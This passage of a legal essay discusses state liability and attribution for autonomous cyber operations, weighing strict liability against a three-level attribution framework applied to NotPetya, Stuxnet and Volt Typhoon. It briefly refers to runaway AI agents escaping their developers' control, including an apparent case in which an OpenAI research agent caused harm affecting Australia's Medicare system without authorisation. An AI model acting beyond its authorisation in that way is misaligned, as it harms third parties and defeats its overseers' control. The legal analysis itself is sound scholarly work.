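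Strict liability would fall on careful and careless governments alike. A government could pass the cost to developers through licences and compulsory insurance, as the United States does with companies that launch rockets, but small developers might not be able to afford the premiums. Some would move to countries that had not joined the treaty. The treaty would also need the United States and China to join, and they host most of the leading developers and would expect to pay most of the claims.

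Even so, strict liability fits runaway agents better than an attribution clause. It doesn't require anyone to pretend that the state performed the act, and it treats loss of control as a risk of launching something powerful. A state that benefits from hosting the industry can reasonably bear some of that risk for foreigners who don't benefit from it.

### Three levels of proof

The Tripartite Attribution Framework concentrates on evidence. As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, restate it, the framework divides attribution of an autonomous cyber operation into three levels, each with its own proof:

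- **Technical attribution** asks which state's system acted. It requires several independent forensic clues, such as reused code and shared servers.
- **Operational attribution** asks who deployed the system. It requires a record identifying the unit or commander that configured and activated it.
- **Command attribution** asks who is answerable for ordering the deployment. It requires proof that a commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

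Control over the particular operation largely gives way to a paper trail leading from the attack to the person who approved it. (The definition of technical attribution still uses the phrase "effective control", but for the state's hold over the system rather than for its part in a given operation.)

Malik and colleagues apply the levels to three operations. NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017, passes the technical level because an American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers set out matching code and infrastructure. No public record shows who authorised it to spread beyond Ukraine. The technical evidence for Stuxnet is strong, but no record of its authorisation has surfaced. The evidence for Volt Typhoon is weak even at the technical level, because the hackers mostly used tools already present on their victims' systems.

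None of the three operations satisfies all the levels on public evidence, which shows how hard the framework could make it for a claimant to prove a case. A deploying state holds the authorisation records and will not hand them over, or may avoid creating them. Existing law requires less. Malik and colleagues themselves argue that if a military cyber command fields a system, Article 4 makes its conduct the state's, with no need to identify the commander. A victim of NotPetya who can prove that Russian military intelligence launched it has therefore already proved enough to attribute the attack to Russia. If a court required all three levels for state responsibility, Russia could avoid responsibility more easily.

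The command level concerns individual guilt, and it is difficult to satisfy even for that purpose. In the case of the Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that knowing of a low risk is not enough to convict a commander. The International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard is broader, but a commander may have no warning before an agent that works in seconds does harm.

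Malik and colleagues propose a further check outside the law of responsibility, under which a government would notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. Of the six committees they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The deploying state would have to keep a record from the start, which might later help establish who approved what.

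The framework would be of little use against the United States in the Medicare case. Australia already knows whose agent it was and that OpenAI's research team authorised it. The US government authorised nothing, so no level of proof could trace the authorisation to it.
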